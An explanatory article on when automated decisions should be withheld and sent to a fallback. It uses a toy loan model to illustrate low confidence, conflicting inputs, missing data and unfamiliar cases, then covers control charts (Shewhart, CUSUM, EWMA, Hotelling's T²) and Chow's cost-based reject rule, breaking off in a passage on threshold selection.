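# When an automated decision should be suspended: low confidence, conflicting inputs, incomplete data and unfamiliar cases

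## What it means to suspend an automated decision

An automated decision system takes in data about a case and produces an outcome, such as approving a loan or blocking a payment, without waiting for a person's approval. *Suspension* means withholding that decision before it takes effect and sending the case to a *fallback*, which may be a person, a request for more data or a safe default. Machine learning researchers also call this abstention, rejection or deferral. A *trigger* is a measurable condition that causes a suspension. The main triggers are low confidence, conflicting inputs, missing data, and a case unlike any the system's builders had data on. The idea predates computers. Since 1924, factory engineers have used control charts to decide when to halt a process, and in 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when to withhold a single uncertain decision.

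### One loan application, four reasons to stop

Take a woman who asks a lender for $15,000. The lender's model estimates the chance that she will repay, and the lender approves if the estimate is above 0.5. Real credit models use many inputs. To keep the arithmetic in view, let this invented one use only yearly income, in thousands of dollars:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 0.05 × income))

The estimate is 0.5 at an income of $40,000 and climbs towards 1 as income grows.

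Suppose she earns $44,000. The estimate is 0.55, just high enough for approval. This is a case of *low confidence*, meaning that the score attached to the decision falls below a level the lender has set. A loan officer should then review the application and weigh things the model leaves out, such as how long she has held her job. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit notices, allows a lender to send a score in a "gray band" to a human assessor. If the assessor then refuses the loan, the lender must give the applicant reasons drawn from both the score and the assessment.

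Now suppose the form states an income of $84,000 but her tax record shows $44,000. These are *contradictory inputs*, meaning that two sources give different values for the same fact. Rechecking the score doesn't help, because the model gives 0.90 with one figure and 0.55 with the other, and neither score shows which figure is correct. She may have changed jobs since the tax year, or someone may have mistyped. The remedy is to reconcile the figures by going back to the sources. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, tells underwriters with documented evidence of a serious credit-report error to have the credit repository correct it and then resubmit the file. If there isn't enough time, the lender may underwrite the loan by hand.

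If the income field is blank, the trigger is *missing data*, and the remedy is to ask the applicant for it. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-6* (2022) is a letter for this purpose, with spaces for the information the lender needs and the deadline for receiving it. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender without enough data to decide may refuse the application as incomplete. A lender that has enough may decide despite the blank, but if it then refuses the application, it cannot give the missing item as the reason.

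Finally, suppose she owns a small import business and every borrower in the model's training data drew a salary. She is an *unfamiliar case*, or *out-of-distribution input*. Such gaps are common in lending because a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) used 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub from 2012. About 46% of the applicants had credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan, so the repayment records include no borrowers with scores that low. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian firms, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. This shows what the model would predict for them, but not whether they would have repaid.

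An officer who has only ever dealt with salaried borrowers can't judge the importer much better than the model can. The importer's file needs to go to someone who knows business owners. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, offered a way to automate this choice. Their method finds the answers that remain plausible for a case and picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. In tests on image classification, it cut the number of labelled examples needed from each expert by up to 91.3%. It still needs some record of how each expert has performed, and there will be little to go on when the kind of case is new to everybody.

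### Thresholds and the two errors

A *confidence score* is a number meant to rise with the chance that a decision is correct. For a yes-or-no decision, it is often the larger of the two probabilities, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. A loan refusal based on a 0.12 chance of repayment therefore has a confidence of 0.88. The *threshold* is the score below which the system suspends the decision. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of hate-speech filtering, includes a system that sends a post to review whenever this score is below 0.965.

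A system with a threshold can go wrong by acting on a decision that is mistaken, or by suspending one that was right. The needless suspension is a *false alarm*. Two quantities track the balance. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those. With N cases in all, N_τ of them scoring at or above the threshold τ, and E_τ errors among those N_τ, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives definitions that amount to

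coverage = N_τ / N  and  selective risk = E_τ / N_τ.

Here are invented figures for 1,000 loan applications, of which the model would get 900 right if it decided them all.

| Threshold | Decided | Wrong decisions | Suspended | False alarms | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 200 | 140 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 500 | 410 | 50% | 2% |

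A threshold of 0.80 prevents 60 wrong automated decisions but causes 140 needless reviews. Raising it to 0.95 prevents 30 more wrong decisions and adds 270 needless reviews, which is nine for each additional error prevented, up from a little over two. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes both extremes as inadequate for practical use, whether a system decides nearly every case but does so badly or is accurate but decides hardly any. The right threshold between them depends on how serious each error is, which Chow's rule converts into a threshold.

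A measure can easily hide those costs. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one that gives the share of cases that a system either accepts and gets right or rejects and would have got wrong. In the table above, this share falls from 90% to 82% to 58% as the threshold rises. Never suspending looks best because the measure treats a needless review as being as bad as a wrong loan decision.

Selective risk also leaves out what happens after the suspension. The 60 errors that the model avoids at the 0.80 threshold disappear only if the loan officer decides those files correctly. In credit, that is far from certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the officer has no more information about the future than the model has.

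### One case or the whole stream

*Case-level suspension* holds back a single application, while *stream-level suspension* halts the whole system because its recent inputs or outputs have changed. Suppose that 2% of applications usually arrive without an income, but this week 30% do. The cause is probably a broken web form, so it makes more sense for the lender to stop the system and fix the form than to write to each applicant. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer. It may not be visible in any single application. For example, average income could fall for a year while every applicant's income stayed well within the familiar range.

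Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main counterpart, runs an automated mortgage assessment that makes case-level stops. Its *Loan Product Advisor® Data Quality and System Messages* (2023) lists the "critical" errors that prevent an assessment, with separate types for missing and incorrect data. A file gets no assessment if it has no income amount, or if it records an investment property whose buyer intends to live in it. The prescribed fix for the second error is to change the occupancy answer to "No", which assumes the property type is correct, although the check shows only that the two entries conflict. Outages have their own error type, with advice to resubmit later. An outage stops every file, but it is not a stream-level suspension in the sense used here, because nobody ordered it on evidence that the data had changed.

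A system can be designed to detect some contradictions without suspending its decision. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022), its software shows lenders "potential red flag" messages to help them detect inconsistencies in a loan file, but these messages do not change the automated recommendation.

Designers have a fair range of fallbacks to choose from once a case is on hold:

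- a person, either whoever is free or a chosen specialist;
- a request to the applicant, or to the source of a record, for new or corrected data;
- a further automatic check, such as the outside tools that *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) proposes for models that analyse code;
- a simpler rule, such as ranking products by popularity when a recommender is unsure;
- a safe default, such as a self-driving car slipping into a defensive driving mode.

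Systems often combine several of these in tiers. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Confidence Thresholding* gives an example in which decisions above 95% confidence proceed, those between 70% and 95% go to extra validation or human review, and the rest get heavy oversight or a conservative default.

A default that is safe for the lender may disadvantage the applicant. Freddie Mac's *Run with Opportunity* tells lenders that a "Caution" result "is not rejection" but a redirection. Yet under the CFPB's sample letter, an applicant who misses the deadline gets no further consideration, which to her is much like a refusal. Sargeant and colleagues add that the delays may affect some groups more than others. Groups that appear rarely in the lending data tend to get uncertain predictions more often, so their files go to manual review more often, where they wait longer and depend more on which officer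 handles them. Sargeant and colleagues propose instead showing the officer every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones in yellow. They argue that this is safer under UK discrimination law, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

### Why one score cannot stand in for four triggers

A single confidence threshold does not catch every decision that should be suspended. The toy model handles the four files as follows when the threshold is 0.80.

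| File | Income the model receives | Estimate of repayment | Confidence | Suspended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | $44,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Contradictory | $84,000, from the form | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| Blank | $0, filled in by the software | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Importer | $400,000, her firm's turnover | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | No |

The problem with the blank file comes partly from how the system handles missing income. Missing data usually lowers confidence if the system treats the missing value as unknown. If similar applicants are equally likely to earn $30,000 or $90,000, averaging the two estimates gives about 0.65, which doesn't meet the threshold for an automated decision, so the system suspends it. If the system enters zero for the missing income instead, it refuses the application with high confidence.

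No such repair is available for the importer. She has entered turnover where salaried applicants enter pay, and the formula converts that very large number into near-certainty without accounting for how many past borrowers resembled her. More generally, Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most ordinary classifiers learn how likely each answer is given the input, but not how common such inputs were in training, so their confidence cannot be used to tell that an input is new. Neural networks have the same problem. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings about softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. One, from Boult and colleagues in 2019, is that errors come "with high confidence if the unknown is far from any known data".

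The contradictory file goes undetected simply because the model saw only one of the two incomes. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* distinguishes a score computed within a single view of a case from disagreement between views, which is a signal from outside any single view.

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested how much the source of uncertainty matters. Raising a confidence threshold improves accuracy at every step only if no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it. This condition nearly held when the uncertainty came from scarce data. Doku then tested film ratings split by date, so that tastes had time to shift, using the number of past observations as the confidence score. Accuracy fell at three steps as the threshold rose, which was no better than suspending decisions at random. Scores based on recency, or on disagreement among several models,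 reduced the number of falls to one or two. The comparison with random suspension rests on one split of one dataset, but the explanation is plausible, since a long history is poor evidence about a customer whose habits have changed.

A system can check for missing data, conflicting inputs and unfamiliar cases before the model runs, but it can compute the model's confidence only afterwards.

### Ambiguity, novelty and "knowledge limits"

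Hendrickx and colleagues sort suspensions into two types. *Ambiguity rejection* covers cases where the model cannot learn the right relation between inputs and answer, either because similar cases have different outcomes or because the model is too simple to capture the pattern. More training data may not help with either problem. *Novelty rejection* covers cases too different from the training examples. The borderline applicant is an example of ambiguity, and the importer is an example of novelty.

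*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. The method tests each possible answer in turn. It first attaches "repays" to the new file, measures how strange the pair looks beside past cases, and calculates what share of cases look at least as strange. If that share exceeds a chosen level, say 0.05, "repays" stays on the list of possible answers. It then does the same for "defaults". If one answer remains, the system decides. Two remaining answers mean the case is ambiguous, and an empty list means it is novel. The result depends heavily on how strangeness is measured. If the measure came from the toy model's own probabilities, only one answer would remain for the importer, and the system would decide the case. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) instead computes two scores,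 one for how close the top two answers are and one for how sparse the training data are around the input.

The split between ambiguity and novelty does not clearly cover the other triggers. The survey lists missing features as a cause of ambiguity, but this refers to information that the model never uses for anybody, not a blank in one person's form. It lists broken sensors as a cause of novelty. It has no category for contradictory sources. The closest is disagreement among several models, but the models can all agree when given the same false income.

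*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a principle called "knowledge limits". Under this principle, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. The report gives two examples of exceeding these limits, using a program that identifies birds. Somebody may show the program an apple, which is outside its domain, or a photograph of a bird too blurred for it to name the species with enough confidence.

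The final wording joins the two conditions with "and", but Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reported that the 2020 draft used "or". The draft would have let a system answer outside its domain whenever its confidence was high, so the toy model could have approved the importer. The final wording rules that out, but the woman with two incomes still meets both conditions, because she draws a salary like everyone in the training data and the model's confidence in her case is 0.90.

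## Control charts for stopping a process (from 1924)

A *control chart* plots a measurement over time between two limits. When a point falls outside them, the people running the process stop it and look for a cause. This is stream-level suspension applied to factory output. Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on telephone equipment at what became Bell Laboratories, introduced the chart in a one-page memo in May 1924. The company had good reason to want uniform parts from its factories because it buried amplifiers and other equipment underground, where repairs were expensive.

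### Ordinary variation and special causes

Some variation in a process is unavoidable. Shewhart's *Quality Control Charts* (1926) lists humidity, temperature, worn machinery and the condition of the workers among its possible sources. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Shewhart asked readers to write the letter "a" over and over. The letters differ however hard the writer tries, but they stay within a range that varies from person to person. Shewhart called a process "controlled" when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. Engineers now call this predictable variation *common-cause* variation. A *special cause*, such as a worn valve, adds variation that the past record does not predict.

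Adjusting a process in response to common-cause variation increases the variation. Suppose a machine fills coffee bags to a target of 500 grams, with a standard deviation (σ, a measure of typical distance from the mean) of 2 grams, and the operator corrects it after every bag, turning it down by 3 grams when a bag is 3 grams too heavy. Each bag's weight is then off by its own random error minus the previous bag's error. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance doubles and the standard deviation rises from 2 grams to about 2.8. Bell's engineers had noticed this effect in their factories by 1920 and needed a rule for which deviations to ignore.

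### The three-sigma chart

Shewhart's chart has a centre line at the process mean μ₀ and limits three standard deviations away on either side. If each point is the average of n readings, the limits are

μ₀ ± 3σ / √n.

For single bags of coffee, the limits are 494 and 506 grams. If the weights follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 0.27% of bags from a stable machine fall outside them. For any distribution, Chebyshev's theorem guarantees that the share is at most one in nine. Shewhart argued that only experience of the limits working, not such theorems, could justify the choice of three standard deviations.

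Engineers use the chart in two phases. In Phase I they collect readings, calculate trial limits and investigate any points outside them. Under the rule in Maghsoodloo's lecture notes on quality control, they remove a point if the operator finds and corrects its cause, but keep it if there is no cause to find, because the signal was a false alarm. They recalculate the limits until the remaining data look stable. In Phase II they hold the limits fixed and compare each new reading with them.

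The usual way to estimate σ from single readings is to average the absolute differences between neighbouring readings and divide by 1.128. A slow drift during Phase I hardly changes those differences, but it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and make the limits too wide to catch the same drift later.

The *average run length* is the mean number of points before a chart signals. It should be long while the process is stable, when every signal is a false alarm, and short after a change. On stable normal data, a three-sigma chart has a 0.0027 chance of a false alarm at each point, so its average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370. If the engineers weigh one bag an hour, day and night, they will stop the machine needlessly about once every 15 days. The gaps between false alarms vary widely, and the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 points is 24%.

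Suppose a valve wears and the mean weight rises by one standard deviation, to 502 grams. The upper limit is now only two standard deviations above the mean. Each point has about a 2.3% chance of falling outside the limits. The average run length is about 44, so the machine overfills bags for nearly two days, on average, before anyone stops it.

### Run rules for patterns inside the limits

A shift that small still leaves a pattern, because most points now lie above the centre line. Western Electric (1956), the Bell System's manufacturing company, published a quality control handbook for its own staff, and Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules* credits the company with the four original tests. The process is out of control if any of these occurs:

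- one point lies more than 3σ from the centre line;
- two out of three successive points lie more than 2σ away on the same side;
- four out of five lie more than 1σ away on the same side;
- eight in a row lie on the same side.

Lloyd Nelson extended the list to eight tests in 1984 and lengthened the last run from eight points to nine. His additions include six points in a row that all rise or all fall, and 15 in a row within 1σ of the centre line. The second pattern suggests that the limits are too wide, although it looks reassuring.

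A rule that signals after eight points in a row on one side of the center line detects small shifts sooner than the three-sigma rule. After a one-sigma upward shift, 84% of points fall above the old center line, and the average wait for a signal is about 19 points, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart. The run rule also adds false alarms. On stable data, each point is equally likely to fall on either side of the line, and a run of eight takes 255 points to appear on average. With both rules in use, false alarms come about once in 150 points instead of once in 370. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) gives a method for calculating exact run lengths when several rules operate together.

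SAS's *Standard Tests for Special Causes* explains why engineers accept this drawback. The alternatives are to sample more, which is often impractical, or to tighten the limits, which also causes more false alarms.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, proposed a chart that accumulates small deviations, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM. Let xᵢ be the i-th reading's distance from the target, in standard deviations. The chart keeps one running total for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

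C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ − k)

Both totals start at zero, and the chart signals when either exceeds a limit h. The *allowance* k is how far a reading can deviate without adding to either total. While the process is stable, the allowance pulls both totals back towards zero. After an upward shift of size δ, C⁺ rises by δ − k per reading on average. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a one-sigma shift adds about 0.5 per reading, so C⁺ reaches the limit after roughly ten readings.

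The best allowance is half the shift that the engineers want to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces this to the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as data arrive. For normal data, the logarithm of the ratio between a reading's probability under a mean of δ and its probability under a mean of 0 is

δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2).

Subtracting k = δ/2 from each reading therefore makes C⁺ a running total of the evidence for a shift, up to a constant factor. Whenever the accumulated evidence favours the stable process, the total resets to zero and the test starts again.

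*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) uses simulated readings whose mean rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* gives the CUSUM for the same data. Here are readings 7 to 16, converted into coffee bags, so the shift comes after bag 4. Both totals start at zero, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

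| Bag | Weight (g) | x | C⁺ | C⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 503.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 498.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 502.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 498.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 502.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 501.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 505.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 501.4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 502.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 504.0 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 0 |

For bag 1, C⁺ is 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. For bag 2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, so C⁺ returns to zero. From bag 5 onwards it never falls, and at bag 10 it reaches 3.6 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 5.1 and the chart signals. A three-sigma chart gives no signal, because no bag weighs more than 506 grams. The CUSUM also helps to date the change. C⁺ was last at zero at bag 4, which in this case correctly places the shift just afterwards.

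The limit h sets the balance between detection delay and false alarms. Lowering it from 5 to 4 cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from about ten readings to about eight, but raises the false alarm rate from about one in 465 readings to about one in 170.

### The EWMA chart

S. W. Roberts proposed another way of using past readings in 1959, the *exponentially weighted moving average* or EWMA. Each new value mixes the latest reading with the previous average:

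zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁,  with z₀ = 0.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25, the latest reading counts for 25%, the one before for 19% and the one before that for 14%. With λ = 1 the past drops out and the result is a Shewhart chart. In units of σ, the limits are

± L √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ] ),

where L plays the part of Shewhart's three. The term in square brackets soon approaches 1, so for λ = 0.25 and L = 3 the limits settle at ±1.13. On the ten coffee bags, z is 0.93 at bag 9 and 1.20 at bag 10, so this chart signals at the same bag as the CUSUM.

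A smaller weight, λ, is better for detecting smaller shifts. For charts that give a false alarm every 500 readings on average, Lucas and Saccucci found that the best λ was 0.05 for a half-sigma shift, 0.12 to 0.15 for a one-sigma shift and about 0.36 for a two-sigma shift.

### Comparing the charts by average run length

The figures below are average run lengths for normally distributed data. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* gives the values for the three-sigma chart and the two-sided CUSUM. Lucas and Saccucci's table has the same CUSUM values and adds those for an EWMA chart that they matched to the CUSUM.

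| Shift in the mean | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.133, L = 2.856) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 33 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart and gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is faster only for shifts larger than about 2.5σ. The gap in speed widens when the charts are set to equal false alarm rates. At one false alarm per 500 readings, Lucas and Saccucci found that a Shewhart chart took 54.6 readings to detect a one-sigma shift, while an EWMA chart with λ = 0.25 took 11.1.

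The CUSUM and the EWMA are about equally good. The EWMA's one weakness is that it is slower to detect a shift that begins while the average is near the opposite limit. In that worst case, the matched chart in the table needs 13.3 readings instead of 10.1 to detect a one-sigma shift. Lucas and Saccucci suggest adding Shewhart limits at 4 to 4.5σ, so that a single extreme reading also causes a signal.

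They also recommend starting the CUSUM's totals at half the limit, instead of at zero, when a process restarts after a stop. The process is more likely than usual to be off target then, because the repair may not have worked. The change cuts the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### Several variables at once

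Separate charts can miss a fault that appears only in the combination of two measurements. Suppose the engineers also record the height of the coffee in each bag. Heavier bags are usually fuller, and the correlation ρ between weight and height is 0.8. One bag is 1.5σ above average in weight but 1.5σ below average in height. Neither value is near its three-sigma limit, but the combination is unusual. The coffee may be damp, or one of the instruments may be faulty.

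The *Mahalanobis distance*, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936, measures how unusual such a combination is. For a list of measurements x, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (the table of variances and of how the measurements vary together), its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The American statistician Harold Hotelling had introduced a closely related statistic, T², in 1931, and applied it to quality control in 1947 using test data on bombsights. For a single new item, T² is D² with the mean and covariance estimated from Phase I data. With two standardised measurements z₁ and z₂, the formula becomes

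T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

For the strange bag, this is (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. A bag 1.5σ high on both measurements scores only (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. If the engineers know the mean and covariance exactly, a limit of 11.8 gives the same false alarm rate as a three-sigma chart, so only the strange bag causes a signal. If they have estimated both from 50 bags, the limit for that rate rises to about 14.0 to allow for estimation error.

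The T² chart also limits false alarms when there are many measurements. Twenty separate three-sigma charts on independent measurements would produce at least one false alarm at 5% of time points, whereas a single T² limit can hold the rate at 0.27%. But a T² of 22.5 shows only that weight and height conflict, not which of them is wrong.

### When the assumptions fail

These run lengths apply when the readings are independent and follow a known distribution, and the engineers know the mean and standard deviation of the stable process.

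Readings taken close together are often not independent. If the level of coffee in the hopper changes slowly, neighbouring bags resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.5, the differences between neighbours are smaller than for independent bags, and the usual estimate of σ is 71% of its true value. The intended three-sigma limits are then only 2.1σ from the mean, and about one stable reading in 30 falls outside them. A CUSUM can also give false alarms, because a string of similar high readings builds up its total although nothing has changed. Engineers can sample less often, or model the dependence and chart the model's prediction errors.

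A poor baseline can do as much damage. With 50 readings, the estimate of σ is typically off by about 10%. If it is 10% too low, a three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about every 144 points on average, instead of every 370. If it is 10% too high, false alarms average more than 1,000 points apart, but real shifts take longer to detect. If the machine was already faulty in Phase I, the limits are calculated from faulty readings, and the fault looks normal on the chart.

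The shape of the distribution matters most when each point on the chart is a single reading, since averages of several readings tend towards the normal curve. In a simulation, Minitab's *Variables Control Charts* found that charts of single readings gave four to five times as many false alarms when the data were not normal. Control charts have spread to health care and fraud detection, where skewed data are common (Chatterjee and Qiu, 2009, *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*). Engineers now also chart the outputs of machine-learning systems. Chatterjee and Qiu tested a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart designed to average 200 readings between false alarms. The average was 202 on normal data, but 670 and 120 on two skewed distributions that were mirror images of each other.

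Chatterjee and Qiu's remedy is to set the limits by *bootstrap*, which means drawing repeated samples from the baseline data instead of assuming a distribution. Their method uses a series of limits, and the one in force depends on how many readings have passed since the CUSUM was last at zero. It works as follows:

1. Smooth the Phase I readings into an estimated distribution and draw new readings from it at random.
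2. Run the CUSUM on these readings and record its values one reading after it leaves zero, two readings after, and so on.
3. For each number of readings, set a limit that only a small share of the recorded values exceed. Beyond a chosen number, such as 50, use one common limit.
4. Simulate complete runs and scale all the limits up or down until the average run length is within 2% of the target.

With 1,000 baseline readings and at least 30 separate limits, the average time to a false alarm was between 184 and 207 readings for all three distributions, against a target of 200. Each figure comes from 100 simulations and has a standard error of roughly 20, so none is clearly off target. On one of the skewed distributions, the bootstrap chart was slower than the ordinary CUSUM to detect a one-sigma shift, taking 48 to 54 readings instead of 36. It was faster on the mirror image of that distribution,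 taking 18 to 29 readings instead of 57.

Chatterjee and Qiu report that about 100 baseline readings are enough for satisfactory results. Those readings must come from a stable process, because the bootstrap reproduces any fault they contain. The method also does not account for dependence between readings, because drawing them independently at random loses their original order.

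## Suspending when confidence is low (from 1957)

Engineers use control charts to decide when to stop a whole process, but holding back one doubtful decision requires a rule that works case by case. C. K. Chow derived one at the computer maker Burroughs for machines that read printed characters. If a smudged character might be a 3 or an 8, the machine could either choose an answer or reject the character. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated this choice as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns each outcome a loss in advance, which is a number for how bad that outcome would be, and the machine takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

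### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right, C_e the cost of an error and C_s the cost of a suspension. Acting on the answer costs C_e with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_e. Suspending costs C_s either way. Acting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) C_e ≤ C_s,

which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − C_s / C_e.

If a review costs $10 and a wrong loan decision costs $200, the threshold is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95. A decision with p = 0.97 has an expected error cost of $6, so the lender should let it through. With p = 0.90 the expected error cost is $20, so the lender should pay for the review.

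When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a review is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get a share r of their files wrong, a suspension costs C_s + rC_e and the threshold falls to 1 − C_s/C_e − r. If loan officers err on 3% of files, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92. If they err on 45%, it falls to 0.5, and the lender may as well let the model decide everything. Reviewers receive the hardest files, so r should be their error rate on those files, not on ordinary ones.

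The cost of suspending can also differ between cases, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for that situation. If a file with foreign documents costs $30 to review, its threshold is 0.85, while the threshold for other files stays at 0.95.

The two kinds of error may have different costs too. Suppose approving a bad loan costs $200 and refusing a good customer costs $50. Let q be the probability of repayment. On average, approval costs no more than a $10 review when 200(1 − q) ≤ 10, which means q is at least 0.95. Refusal costs no more than the review when 50q ≤ 10, which means q is at most 0.20. An officer reviews the applications in between.

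The system only needs to determine which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Engineers can therefore train a model to predict only whether the probability exceeds 0.8.

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are true. Each case adds either (1 − p)C_e or C_s to the total expected cost, and the rule always picks the smaller of the two, so no other rule that uses the same probabilities can have a lower total. The rule also gives the fewest expected errors for a fixed number of suspensions, which was Chow's alternative goal in 1957. The suspended cases are the ones most likely to be wrong, so exchanging any of them for an accepted case cannot reduce the expected errors.

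*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 suspends another 1% of all cases. Each of these had a 4% to 5% chance of being wrong, so the automated errors fall by about 0.045% of all cases. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at every threshold without anyone checking the answers.

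The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.97 to 1,000 decisions, but only 900 are right. The rule lets them all through, and the 100 errors cost $20,000, twice what the reviews would have cost. If the model instead gives a score of 0.90 to 1,000 decisions and 980 are right, the lender spends $10,000 on reviews to avoid $4,000 of errors.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images. If a model is overconfident about wheat fields but not about water, a higher threshold for wheat alone compensates. Separate thresholds help when errors run in the same direction throughout a class, but they help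 less when errors are scattered within it, such as a network's confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

True probabilities are rarely available, so engineers usually choose the threshold using cases whose right answers they know. They sort these cases from highest to lowest confidence score, then work down the list, recording the coverage and selective risk so far at each point. Plotting one against the other gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Each threshold tried on the invented lender's 1,000 applications gives one point on the lender's curve.

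With a curve and a set of costs, the choice is arithmetic. Here are the lender's totals with $10 reviews.

| Threshold | Automated errors | Reviews | Total cost at $200 an error | Total cost at $50 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 200 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 500 | $7,000 | $5,500 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.95 when an error costs $200 and 0.80 when it costs $50. Both values match Chow's formula.

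Many organisations set an accuracy target instead of costs, and the target is easy to confuse with Chow's threshold. A 95% accuracy target applies to the average of the decided cases, while Chow's threshold of 0.95 applies to the least certain case that the system decides. The lender meets the target with a threshold of only 0.80, because 760 of the 800 decisions are right. At $200 an error, aiming for 95% average accuracy costs the lender $3,000 more than using Chow's threshold.

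Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, instead start from a fixed number of reviews and work out which yes-or-no decisions should get them, assuming accurate probabilities and perfect reviewers. Reviewing a case removes an expected min(p, 1 − p) errors, where p is now the probability of "yes". This is largest at p = 0.5, so reviewers should take the cases nearest 0.5, however the scores are distributed. The answer changes if the goal is a high F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" decisions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found. The best cut-off is then half the F1 score, or 0.4 for an F1 of 0.8, and the cases most worth reviewing are no longer centred on 0.5.

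A threshold chosen on a small sample can look good by luck. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict, such as "the first answer is better". When its confidence was below a threshold, the researchers sent the case to OpenAI's GPT-6, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. They wanted the lowest threshold at which the two models together were no more than two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone.

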